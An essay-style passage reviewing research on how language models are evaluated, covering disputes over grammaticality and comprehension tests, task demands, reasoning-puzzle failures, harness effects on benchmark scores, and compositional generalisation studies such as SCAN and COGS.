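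It nearly always did. The exception was centre embedding, in which one clause interrupts another. One ungrammatical example, slightly shortened, is "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen", which lacks a verb such as "won" after "hired". People were right about such sentences only 47.1% of the time. The differences in probability also predicted which sentences people accepted. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the field, concludes that these results strongly qualify the original negative finding.

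Hu and colleagues also found problems with the answer key. For example, 43% of the participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the answer key counts as ungrammatical. People and models had also done different tasks, since people pressed one of two keys while the models could write anything. When given the same instructions as people, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than the human participants. This is a limited refutation of the original study, which tested neither model. Davinci2 and davinci3, which it did test, still performed close to chance.

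Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, accused their critics of holding people and models to different standards. A person can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. If probabilities measure a model's knowledge of grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Even the best threshold sorted only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same as when the models were asked directly.

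Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answered that no such threshold should exist, even for a model with perfect grammar. The probability of a sentence depends on its grammar and also on how likely anyone is to express its message. Suppose that a speaker wants to express message $m$, makes an error with small probability $\varepsilon$, and can make $K$ different errors. In simplified form, the probabilities of the correct sentence $s$ and of a version $s'$ with one error are then

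$$P(s)\approx P(m)\,(1-\varepsilon), \qquad P(s')\approx P(m)\,\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K},$$

so the correct version is $K/\varepsilon$ times as likely. The probability of the message cancels out, which is why the comparison works within a pair. Between sentences with different messages it doesn't cancel, and it can easily outweigh the grammar. GPT-2, for instance, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", since people on Earth seldom write about several moons.

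The results fitted this account. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs. When Hu and colleagues mixed all the sentences together, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. This is a good defence of comparing pairs, but it also implies that a sentence's probability is not a judgment about its grammar. A model that does well on pairs is sensitive to certain contrasts, but it may not be able to tell whether a single sentence is grammatical.

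In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for that information inside the network. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences, made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the numbers the network computes as it processes them. On single sentences that people had labelled, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probabilities did. It did worse than probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, as expected if it tracked grammar rather than likelihood.

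The probe was trained only on English, yet it worked to some extent in other languages. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, it ranked a random pair of Swedish sentences correctly 83% of the time, compared with 66% for sentence probabilities. It scored 67% in Chinese and 65% in Russian. The network evidently contains some information about grammar that doesn't show up in sentence probabilities. But extracting this information doesn't prove that the model uses it when it writes or answers questions.

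The dispute is partly about which ability the researchers mean. The models of 2023 were bad at judging sentences on request, and the second part of Hu's reply confirms this for the two oldest. But a model that nearly always prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair has learned a good deal about English grammar, so its poor judgments on request don't show that it has learned none of the relevant rules. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) describes the same gap between using a language and making explicit judgments about it, especially in smaller models. Models often began by paraphrasing the sentence, which could remove the feature they were supposed to judge.

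Dentella and colleagues had anticipated the objection that they used the wrong test. They replied that if defenders can reject any test a model fails as unsuitable, nothing could ever refute the claim that models have human-like language abilities. This concern is fair, and an objector can address it by naming the obstacle, removing it and checking whether the model improves. Performance rose sharply when Hu's group used the models' probabilities instead of asking them the question. It hardly changed when the group gave the two oldest models the instructions people had received. The second result shows that removing a supposed obstacle can fail to help, so the objection is testable.

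### Simple questions about who kissed whom

For their next study, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, the critics (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024) wrote 40 questions about very short texts and none about grammar. One text reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. They put each question to each of seven models six times, three with no limit on length and three with a request for one word. Four hundred people answered the same questions. The abstract gives a total of 26,680 answers, but the counts in the methods section, 1,680 from models and 24,000 from people, add up to 25,680.

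As a group, the models performed no better than chance, but their individual results varied widely. GPT-4 was right 83% of the time, Llama 2 and Falcon 66%, and Google's Bard less than half the time. An average over seven products from different companies is weak evidence of what any one of them can do, and even weaker evidence of what language models in general can do.

Dentella and colleagues add that 51 of the people made no mistakes, while GPT-4 made some, so the best model did worse than the best people. But most of the participants, 349 people, also made at least one mistake, and they presumably understand English. An imperfect score alone therefore doesn't show a lack of understanding, and GPT-4's score is not enough to support the paper's broader conclusion that models may be missing a mechanism for composing meanings.

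Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, gave the questions to 120 new participants. Half saw the statement and the question together and were right 85.2% of the time. The other half, who could not reread the statement once they had seen the question, were right 73.0% of the time. GPT-4 had scored 81% in the one-word setting. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that the original study didn't include, answered every question correctly.

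People who could reread the text are a better comparison for GPT-4 than people who couldn't, because a language model can use the whole text when it answers. GPT-4 was slightly less accurate than the people who could reread. The result for o1 holds whichever group it is compared with. It settles whether language models can answer these 40 questions, but not whether the older models could.

Some of the errors were also debatable. In one item, Steve hugs Molly, Molly kisses Donna, and the question is whether Molly was kissed "in this context". The expected answer is "no", but people often return a kiss. Verbs like "kiss", "hug" and "greet" appeared in 40% of the questions, and both people and several models made more errors on those questions. When Goldberg and colleagues had two people regrade the models' longer answers, they concluded that the original researchers had graded a quarter of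 them too harshly or incorrectly.

Some of the weaknesses from 2023 remain. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models it tested in English leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current models, including reasoning models, still have extreme preferences for one answer, which is "yes" for some models and "no" for others.

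That benchmark reports the lower of a model's accuracies on the two kinds of question, because the average can seem acceptable even when one accuracy is near 100% and the other is near zero. By that standard, davinci3 would have scored about 16% on the grammar test instead of 56%. An answer bias can also make a model look more capable than it is. Several models scored higher on one part of the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* because they leaned towards "yes", which was the correct answer to most of the questions there.

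### Demands that have nothing to do with the ability

Developmental psychologists have long known that a young child can have an ability and still fail a test of it because the instructions are complicated. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank looked for the same effect in language models. They tested 13 models on analogies, reasoning, word prediction and grammar, each in an easier and a harder format. For grammar, for example, the easier format was to compare the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences, and the harder one was to ask the model about the sentences.

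Models did worse in the harder formats, and the drop tended to be larger for smaller or less trained models. A harder format can therefore exaggerate the difference in ability between a small model and a large one. It can also make an ability appear to emerge suddenly as models grow, when only the skill of handling the format is new.

People often get help with these demands. In a study first released in 2022, Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind re-examined research in which people had outperformed language models on sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions and practice with feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, still less information than the people had received, a large model outperformed the people, even on more deeply nested sentences. The human data also suggested that people may have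 done no better than chance on the hardest structures at first.

A handful of example sentences in a prompt could hardly teach a model the grammar of English, though a defender of the original comparison could say that they teach it the rule. More plausibly, the examples showed the model which of its many habits the task called for, something the human participants had also needed to learn. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) regards it as a bias to apply human standards to models without justifying them, or to refuse to recognise abilities that work differently from ours.

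### Long puzzles and the limits of an answer

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, used reasoning models' failures on puzzles as evidence of limits in their reasoning. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves. The rule stays the same as the puzzle grows, so a solver who understands it should be able to solve larger versions.

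Reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones. As the puzzles neared that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although their output limits allowed more. Giving them the correct procedure in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits and had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

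Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen said that models had stopped because a full list of moves would be too long, and that they did well when asked for a program to generate the list. Lawsen also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, have no solution, and that the researchers had counted models as failing when they didn't solve them. Lawsen had written the reply partly as a joke and later acknowledged errors in it, but the point about the impossible puzzles is correct.

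The limit on length explains less, because ten discs require 1,023 moves, which would probably have fitted into the space available. Occasional slips could matter more. A model that gets each move right with probability 99.9% would complete all 1,023 correctly only 36% of the time, and many people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake in a list that long. But slips alone don't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the harder puzzles or gained so little from being given the procedure.

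A model could write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi by reproducing one from memory, since such programs appear in many textbooks. A fairer test would use an unfamiliar puzzle with an equally simple rule.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran parts of the experiment. When they let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer had to be very long, the models still had trouble at about eight discs. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Some of the original failures therefore came from a real weakness in carrying out a long procedure, and others came from an error in the test.

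### When a harness changes the score

In a newer case, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the unfamiliar puzzles of its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one suited to OpenAI's models. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the text it has available while it works.

Someone could argue from the first figure alone that GPT-6 Astra lacks part of the ability to learn new rules, since people can solve all the environments. The second figure undermines that argument if the harness only removed an obstacle, but not if it supplied part of the ability.

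One way to decide is to ask what information the harness adds. If it only keeps the model's own notes from earlier moves, which would otherwise be lost as the record grows, it works like a notebook, and the model still had to discover everything in those notes. If it contains hints about how such puzzles work, or uses separate software to pick out the important observations, it does some of the work the benchmark is meant to test. Context management sounds more like the notebook, but deciding what to keep is also part of learning from experience, so the name alone doesn't show which kind of help the harness gives.

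If the harness works like a notebook, it should also help on long tasks unlike these puzzles, and similar features should help other companies' models. If the gain appears only on ARC-AGI-3, the harness probably contains something specific to the benchmark. Researchers could test this on other tasks and models, and could switch off the harness's features one by one to see which raise the score.

Both scores are useful in the meantime. ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which makes sense for comparing models. The 99.9% is a better guide to what an OpenAI customer can achieve with the same features, because it measures the model and its harness together.

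### What a passed test shows

Critics of the argument from success dispute the assumption that a test shows the same thing in a model as in a person. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing humanity's last exam* (2026) says that a test of human ability measures something real in people but only test performance in an AI system. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* says that a model that beats people on a benchmark named after a general ability hasn't necessarily surpassed them in that ability. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that did well on natural language inference because certain keywords happened to go with certain answers.

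*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) makes the most detailed case that benchmark scores can overstate a model's abilities. Published questions end up in training data, and developers choose designs that raise benchmark scores. Similarly, coaching people for an IQ test raises their scores but makes the test worse at predicting how they will do on other tasks. On the science benchmark SciEval, GPT-4 answered 65% of the published physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones.

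Fodor also doubts that tests which require insight from people require it from models. FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so a model could be marked correct even if it used a superficial method. He also cites an experiment in which models were trained on neuroscience articles with all the letters in reverse order. These models predicted the results of studies about as well as models trained on normal text, and both did better than human experts. The models can't have been using the features that a human reader relies on.

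In February 2025, Fodor saw strong reasons to doubt that reasoning models had overcome these problems. Models later achieved near-perfect scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems, most of which Epoch AI keeps private. OpenAI's access to part of the benchmark is still a reason for caution, but memorisation is a poor explanation for solving private problems. Even if the method is superficial, solving nearly all of them means it generalises well within that kind of mathematics. The scores don't show whether it generalises further, so they don't refute that part of Fodor's argument.

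There is also some tension in Fodor's case. He rejects success on benchmarks because a test designed for people may not be valid for models, yet he cites the failures in Dentella's grammar test as evidence that models lack competence. If a test's format can overstate a model's competence, it can also understate it. Fodor could answer that he is denying only *robust* competence, which does not break down when the question changes. The failures are good evidence for that narrower claim.

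Marina Mancoridis and colleagues made the objection more precise in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A teacher can use a few questions to check whether a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and correct answers rule those out. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, it may answer the same questions correctly and still be wrong about the concept elsewhere.

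Suppose that anyone who misunderstands a concept would miss at least one of five exam questions. Then a person who answers all five correctly understands it. But a model could misunderstand the concept in a way people don't, answer those five correctly, and miss a sixth. Human exams are valid for models only if models can misunderstand concepts only in ways similar to ours.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time, but they did much worse at using the concepts they had defined correctly. Their average score for classifying examples was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing. If guessing is right half the time, they misclassified more than a quarter of the examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a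 poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

This is strong evidence that a correct definition doesn't establish that these models can use a concept. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand concepts in a way people don't, because students also recite definitions they can't apply. To measure the difference, researchers would have to give people the same definitions and exercises. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may be more consistent.

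The argument also applies to failure. When a person fails an easy question, we can infer a gap in their knowledge because we know how human abilities are related. If models' abilities are related differently, we can't make the same inference about a model. A model that misjudges "I eated an apple" might still use the past tense correctly in everything it writes, which would be very odd in a person.

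Tests of models can still be useful. Researchers can find out what a score predicts for models by giving many models both the test and the tasks it is supposed to represent. If models that define concepts well also use them well, asking for definitions is a good test for models, whether or not it works for the same reason as it does in people. Checking this takes more work than borrowing a human exam, and researchers have to repeat it as models change.

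### What the two inferences are for

Someone who wants to rely on a model may not need to know whether it has the ability being tested. If a pharmacy's chatbot sometimes confuses two doses, it doesn't matter to the patient whether the model lacks medical knowledge or has it but fails because of the question's wording. One confirmed failure can justify adding a check, because it shows that the error can happen under those conditions. Whether the chatbot is worth using at all then depends on how often the error happens.

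The cause matters more to the people who have to fix the error. A better prompt or harness may help if the format is keeping the model from using knowledge it has. If the knowledge is missing, changing the prompt will probably just move the failure to another question.

When testers judge how dangerous a model is, a single success can matter more than many failures. Suppose a model breaks into a computer network in one of 20 attempts. An attacker can try again, so a pass@1 of 5% is not very reassuring. It also doesn't matter whether the model understood what it was doing, provided that it really got in. The objections to the argument from success apply again when testers use a substitute, such as a multiple-choice exam on computer security, because a model can pass the exam and still be unable to carry out an attack.

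When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the result is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to remove obstacles to its success. Testers who measured GPT-6 Astra's ability to learn unfamiliar rules with only the standard harness would have scored it at 62.7%, while anyone using the other harness could have got a much higher score from it. A company choosing software to sort invoices doesn't need this much caution, because it can test the model with the harness it plans to use and judge it by the results.

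## Compositionality in language: definitions and tests

Dentella and colleagues concluded from their questions about who kissed whom that language models may lack a mechanism for composing meanings. A model without such a mechanism could handle every word and construction in a sentence and still get the sentence wrong, because its training data never combined them. Researchers began to look for such failures long before ChatGPT, and some of their tests control exactly which combinations appear in a network's training data.

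### The property and the skill

Compositionality is first of all a property of languages. In a compositional language, the meanings of the parts and their arrangement fix the meaning of the whole. If $m(E)$ is the meaning of an expression $E$ with the parts $E_1,\dots,E_n$, then

$$m(E) = f\bigl(m(E_1),\dots,m(E_n)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the way of combining them. English mostly fits this description. A trench coat is a coat, but a turncoat is a traitor, and nobody could work that out from "turn" and "coat".

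Compositionality also names the skill of handling new combinations of known parts. A tourist who has memorised a phrasebook speaks a compositional language but can't say anything that isn't in the book. Language models train on far more text than any phrasebook holds, so a tester can easily mistake memorisation for this skill.

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, split compositionality into parts that researchers can test separately. One part is systematicity, the ability to handle related combinations alike. Someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Another is productivity, the ability to handle longer or deeper combinations than those seen before. Someone who has only seen sentences like "Noah knew that the cat danced" can also understand "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced". A third is substitutivity, which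 concerns replacing a word with a synonym. A reader who learns that the cat is under the sofa should give the same answer whether the question uses "sofa" or "couch".

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor (not the Fodor who wrote *Line Goes Up?*) and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain human thought. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, present the argument as a dilemma. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

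1. Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. A theory of the mind has to explain why such abilities come together.
3. They come together if thoughts consist of symbols that the mind rearranges by rules, as sentences consist of words.
4. A neural network either works with such symbols and rules or it doesn't.
5. If it doesn't, nothing in its design makes it systematic. Someone could train it to handle one of the two thoughts and not the other.
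6. If it does, the symbols and rules explain the systematicity, and the network is only the machinery that runs them.
7. So neural networks offer no explanation of thought that could compete with symbols and rules.

The conclusion is about explanation, so a network's success on tests isn't enough to refute it. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that a successful network must contain symbols and rules somewhere. But tests can show whether a network with no built-in symbols learns to behave systematically at all, which many of their followers doubted.

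Lake and Baroni (2023) describe two main replies in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. Some critics reject the first premise and say that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. Others say that simple networks may have the weakness but that better designs overcome it. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objects instead that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can easily write a rule that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John".

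Millière and Buckner describe another reply, which challenges the fifth step. A network might represent the parts of a sentence as overlapping patterns of numbers and combine them without ever treating one part as a separate symbol. It would then be systematic in its own way. They add that behaviour alone can't show whether a network does this or has learned something equivalent to symbols, and that philosophers still disagree about what would count as such an equivalent.

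### SCAN: turning commands into actions

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the old thought experiment into a test. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions.

| Command | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

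Lake and Baroni trained small recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, from scratch on some of the commands and tested them on others. They tried 180 variants in every experiment, so an unlucky choice of design is unlikely to explain the failures.

| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
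| "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

On the random split, a network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the rest right. But a random split leaves little in the test set that is unfamiliar. Even in a run that trained on 2% of the commands, every test command without "and" or "after" had also appeared in the training set, either alone or inside a longer command.

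The gap between "turn left" and "jump" shows that the networks relied on having seen an action in many contexts. LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", while JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump". A different problem with the longer commands was that the networks often stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced them to produce the right number of actions, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

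The "jump" test is arguably unfair. People know that one can jump twice, but a network trained on "jump" only as a complete command has no evidence that it is the same sort of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni saw this problem and added some combinations with "jump" to the training set. With eight of them, the best network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The networks did learn to combine the word, but gradually and from many more examples than a person would need.

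*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) avoided the problem of the new word by testing new combinations of words that were all familiar from other combinations, and found that networks still failed. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. It reversed the task, so that networks had to work out the command from the actions. Networks that did well on SCAN didn't always do well on the reverse, so a high SCAN score can overstate compositional skill.

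### COGS: turning sentences into meanings

SCAN covers very little of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a larger test in which a network translates sentences into logical formulas. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the correct formula is

*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄).

It describes an event in which a hedgehog eats the cake. The numbers are word positions in the sentence, counting from zero.

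The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps. For example, the word "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. The test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap. Kim and Linzen trained a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and two types of recurrent network. The networks got 96% to 99% of ordinary new sentences right. On the sentences that tested the gaps, average accuracy was 35% for the transformer and 32% and 16% for the recurrent networks.

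Most of the 21 kinds put a known word into a known structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three kinds need a new structure, and the networks scored at or near zero on them. In training, phrases like "on the plate" followed only the object, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and the networks failed on sentences like "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase follows the subject. The training data also included clauses nested up to two levels deep, and the networks failed almost completely at three or more. People can understand three to five levels of such nesting.

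A network five times as large did no better. With 100 training examples of each new word instead of one, all three types improved, but this could only help with new words, not new structures.

The low scores are harder to interpret because an answer counts as correct only if the whole formula matches. A network that works out who did what but writes one wrong number gets no credit. According to *ReCOGS* (2023), three incidental details of the notation affect the scores enough to put the test's validity in doubt. Kim and Linzen had checked for one such effect and found that only 0.5% of the errors on deeper nesting had the right structure but wrong numbers, while in 90.3% the network had stopped too early. The numbering alone doesn't explain those failures, though the length of the formulas may explain some.

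COGS also tests only whether networks extend a pattern, but correct English requires knowing when a pattern doesn't apply. Speakers say "Emma gave the museum the book" but not "Emma donated the museum the book". A network that extended every pattern to every verb could get a perfect score on COGS and still make mistakes that English speakers don't.

### A network that practises composition

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in a 2023 paper, using a transformer and a different kind of training. The training consists of many short episodes, each with its own small invented language. In each episode, the network sees a few example instructions with their answers, then has to answer a new instruction. One episode might show what "jump", "jump twice" and "skip" mean and ask for "skip twice". The words and their meanings change in the next episode, so the network can't reuse them, but a procedure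 for working out meanings from examples and combining them helps in every episode. This kind of training, which improves a network's ability to learn new tasks, is called meta-learning.

To compare the network with people, Lake and Baroni gave 25 participants 14 examples in a made-up language and asked them to respond to ten new instructions with rows of coloured circles. For example, if "zup" means a yellow circle, "zup fep" means three yellow circles and "wif" means a green circle, then "wif fep" should mean three green circles.

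| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct on answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translate each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The close match in the first row is less remarkable because Lake and Baroni, to model human behaviour including its mistakes, mixed typical human errors into the training answers at about the rate people had made them. They also report the most systematic of ten training runs. More importantly, this network, a standard transformer with no built-in symbols, learned to use new words systematically. It answered every instruction correctly when it gave its most probable answer instead of a random sample.

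The human results also support those who doubt that people are perfectly systematic. Participants answered incorrectly about one time in five, and many of their errors followed simple habits, such as keeping the circles in the same order as the words.

With a similar method, the network made errors on fewer than 1% of items in the parts of SCAN and COGS that test new words and new combinations of words, including the notorious "jump" commands. It got every item wrong on SCAN's longer commands and on the three kinds of new structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni regard these as tests of productivity, which they treat as largely separate from systematicity. The network did produce longer answers in the game with coloured circles, perhaps because its training episodes included practice at that.

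A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could point out that the network became systematic only because its trainers created thousands of exercises for that purpose. This is consistent with the fifth step of the argument, since the network's design didn't make it systematic. But the result refutes the claim that a standard network could never learn to behave systematically.

### Does ChatGPT show a wall?

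Large language models don't get such exercises, at least not by design. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, argue that deep learning has stalled on composition, and that more computing power alone won't solve the problem. The group includes Marcus and the researchers behind the earlier grammar tests. They gave 26 prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort, ran each one three times, and had no human participants.

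The model did well on the first seven prompts, which included counting the r's in "strawberry" and working out who a pronoun refers to. It did badly on most of the others. It accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which sounds fine but makes no sense. It also accepted a string of invented words, "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts", that Murphy and colleagues say has one word too many. When they asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it wrote a strange but grammatical one.

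In one prompt, the model had to judge 16 sentences. It recognised all 11 ungrammatical ones but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones. In another prompt, it sorted 24 sentences into four levels of acceptability. It put only one of the ten sentences that linguists regard as partly acceptable in that group.

People make some of these errors too. Linguists call sentences like the one about Beijing "illusions" because many readers accept them at first. The model also failed to notice the missing verb in "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", but in the earlier dispute about grammar tests, people judged sentences of this type correctly less than half the time. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they lack human scores on the same prompts, which makes it hard to say which of o3-mini's errors an ordinary speaker would not make.

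Other prompts set tasks that few speakers could do. One required two sentences with different grammatical violations, the second caused by the first, and a diagram in the style of a particular linguistic theory. Some entries in the answer key are also debatable. For example, "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" counts as grammatical because Saul could be a prize, perhaps a pet of that name.

O3-mini looks better than the 2023 models at spotting ungrammatical sentences. The three models in Dentella's first study tended to answer "yes" and did no better than chance on these sentences. O3-mini identified all 11, but the sentences were different and it tended to answer "no". Sixteen sentences are too few to measure either the improvement or the shift towards "no" well.

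The conclusion about a wall goes well beyond these results. To show that progress has stopped, researchers would need to give the same test to a series of models and find that the later or larger ones do no better. Murphy and colleagues tested a single model, which was small. They also present their findings as a challenge to a more favourable study by Gašper Beguš and colleagues, who reported that GPT-4 could recognise ambiguous sentences and that OpenAI's o1 built sentences with embedded clauses without being told to. The two groups gave different tasks to different models, so both groups' observations can be correct.

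### When larger networks learn to combine

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested directly whether size helps. They used multilayer perceptrons, the plainest kind of neural network, rather than language models. The tasks were artificial, so the researchers knew exactly which parts each one contained.

Each task combines a few modules from a fixed set. A module is a table of numbers $\Theta_k$, and a task adds up the chosen modules with weights $z_k$ to turn an input $x$ into an output:

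$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{k} z_k \Theta_k x\Bigr).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\Omega$ is a final step that all tasks share. The network under test receives $x$ and a description of the task, and must produce the right output. The number of possible tasks grows very fast, since 16 modules give 560 ways to choose three and 8,008 ways to choose six, before the weights vary.

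Redhardt and colleagues trained networks on some combinations and tested them on others. Performance on the new combinations improved as the number of training tasks grew, and larger networks did better if they had enough data. The number of training tasks needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. They also proved that a network can approximate all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially more. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a network, which they say is an open question.

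For this result, the training tasks must include every module, and no group of modules may appear only by itself. When the training tasks broke either condition, the networks did much worse on new combinations. SCAN's "jump" test breaks something like the second condition, because "jump" never appears with any other word. If the comparison holds, the drop to 1.2% reflects the training set more than the limits of what recurrent networks can learn. The gaps in training would also explain why a few dozen mixed examples helped so much, while a larger transformer with the same gaps did no better on COGS.

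Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, reached a compatible result with networks that process images. A greater variety of combinations helped, but simply adding more data did not.

This counts against the general view that standard networks can't overcome their problems with composition by getting larger, though it doesn't refute Murphy and colleagues' observations about English. Whether size helps a language model depends on whether its training text covers enough combinations, and nobody knows the full set of parts from which real text is built. Redhardt and colleagues name this as a limit of their work.

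Their experiments also bear on whether language has a special role. They described the tasks to the networks in six ways, including a simple verbal instruction, a list of numbers and a handful of examples. When each task combined three of 16 modules, the networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 (1 is perfect) on new combinations with all six kinds of description. The verbal instruction worked no better than the list of numbers, so in this artificial setting a network can learn to combine parts without help from language.

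### Adjectives, nouns and what a model represents

The title of Murphy and colleagues' paper refers to what ChatGPT represents, but they examined only its answers. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) examined both representations and answers, using phrases such as "red car". They tested four families of open models, including a basic version, a version further trained to follow instructions, and a larger version of each. All are small by current standards, with between 2 and 14 billion parameters.

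In the first task, AddOne, the model has to decide whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. If the runner set a new record, the runner set a record. But if the police arrested an alleged thief, they may not have arrested a thief. Dhar and colleagues use this as a test of substitutivity, although adding an adjective is not quite the same as replacing an expression with an equivalent one. The second task, PLANE, tests systematicity. A red car is a red vehicle, for example, but a small elephant is not a small animal. The third, CompComb, has 45 items. In one, the model has to decide whether "trenchcoat" or "turncoat" is closer in meaning to "coat".

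| Basic / instruction-trained / larger | AddOne | PLANE | CompComb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 78.0 / 18.0 / 78.5 | 36.7 / 33.7 / 35.4 | 66.7 / 72.6 / 45.9 |
| CodeLlama | 78.5 / 75.4 / 54.9 | 33.3 / 42.7 / 33.3 | 95.6 / 71.1 / 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.6 / 20.9 / 12.6 | 33.3 / 34.6 / 38.1 | 77.0 / 73.3 / 71.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 78.5 / 29.6 / 59.8 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 36.8 | 77.0 / 73.3 / 45.2 |

Larger models and models with instruction training often did worse. Dhar and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on each model's internal states. The classifiers picked out the right answers better than chance, whatever the model's size or training. They conclude that the models reliably develop compositional representations but don't consistently turn them into right answers.

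The scores suggest a simpler explanation for the bad answers, which is that some models may be giving the same answer to every question. AddOne and PLANE use weighted F1, which averages a model's success on the "yes" items and the "no" items. If half the right answers are "yes", a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 33.3, and one that flips a coin scores about 50. Five of the twelve PLANE scores are 33.3, and none reaches 50. On AddOne, three models score 78.5, which also fits a constant answer if that answer is right about 85% of the time. Instruction training may then have changed which answer the models tend to give more than it changed any skill with adjectives.

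The evidence from inside the networks is also limited. The classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled examples, so some of their accuracy may come from that training rather than from the networks' representations. It also isn't clear that the models use this information, as with Wang and colleagues' probe for grammar. Dhar and colleagues say they haven't shown a causal link between the representations and the answers.

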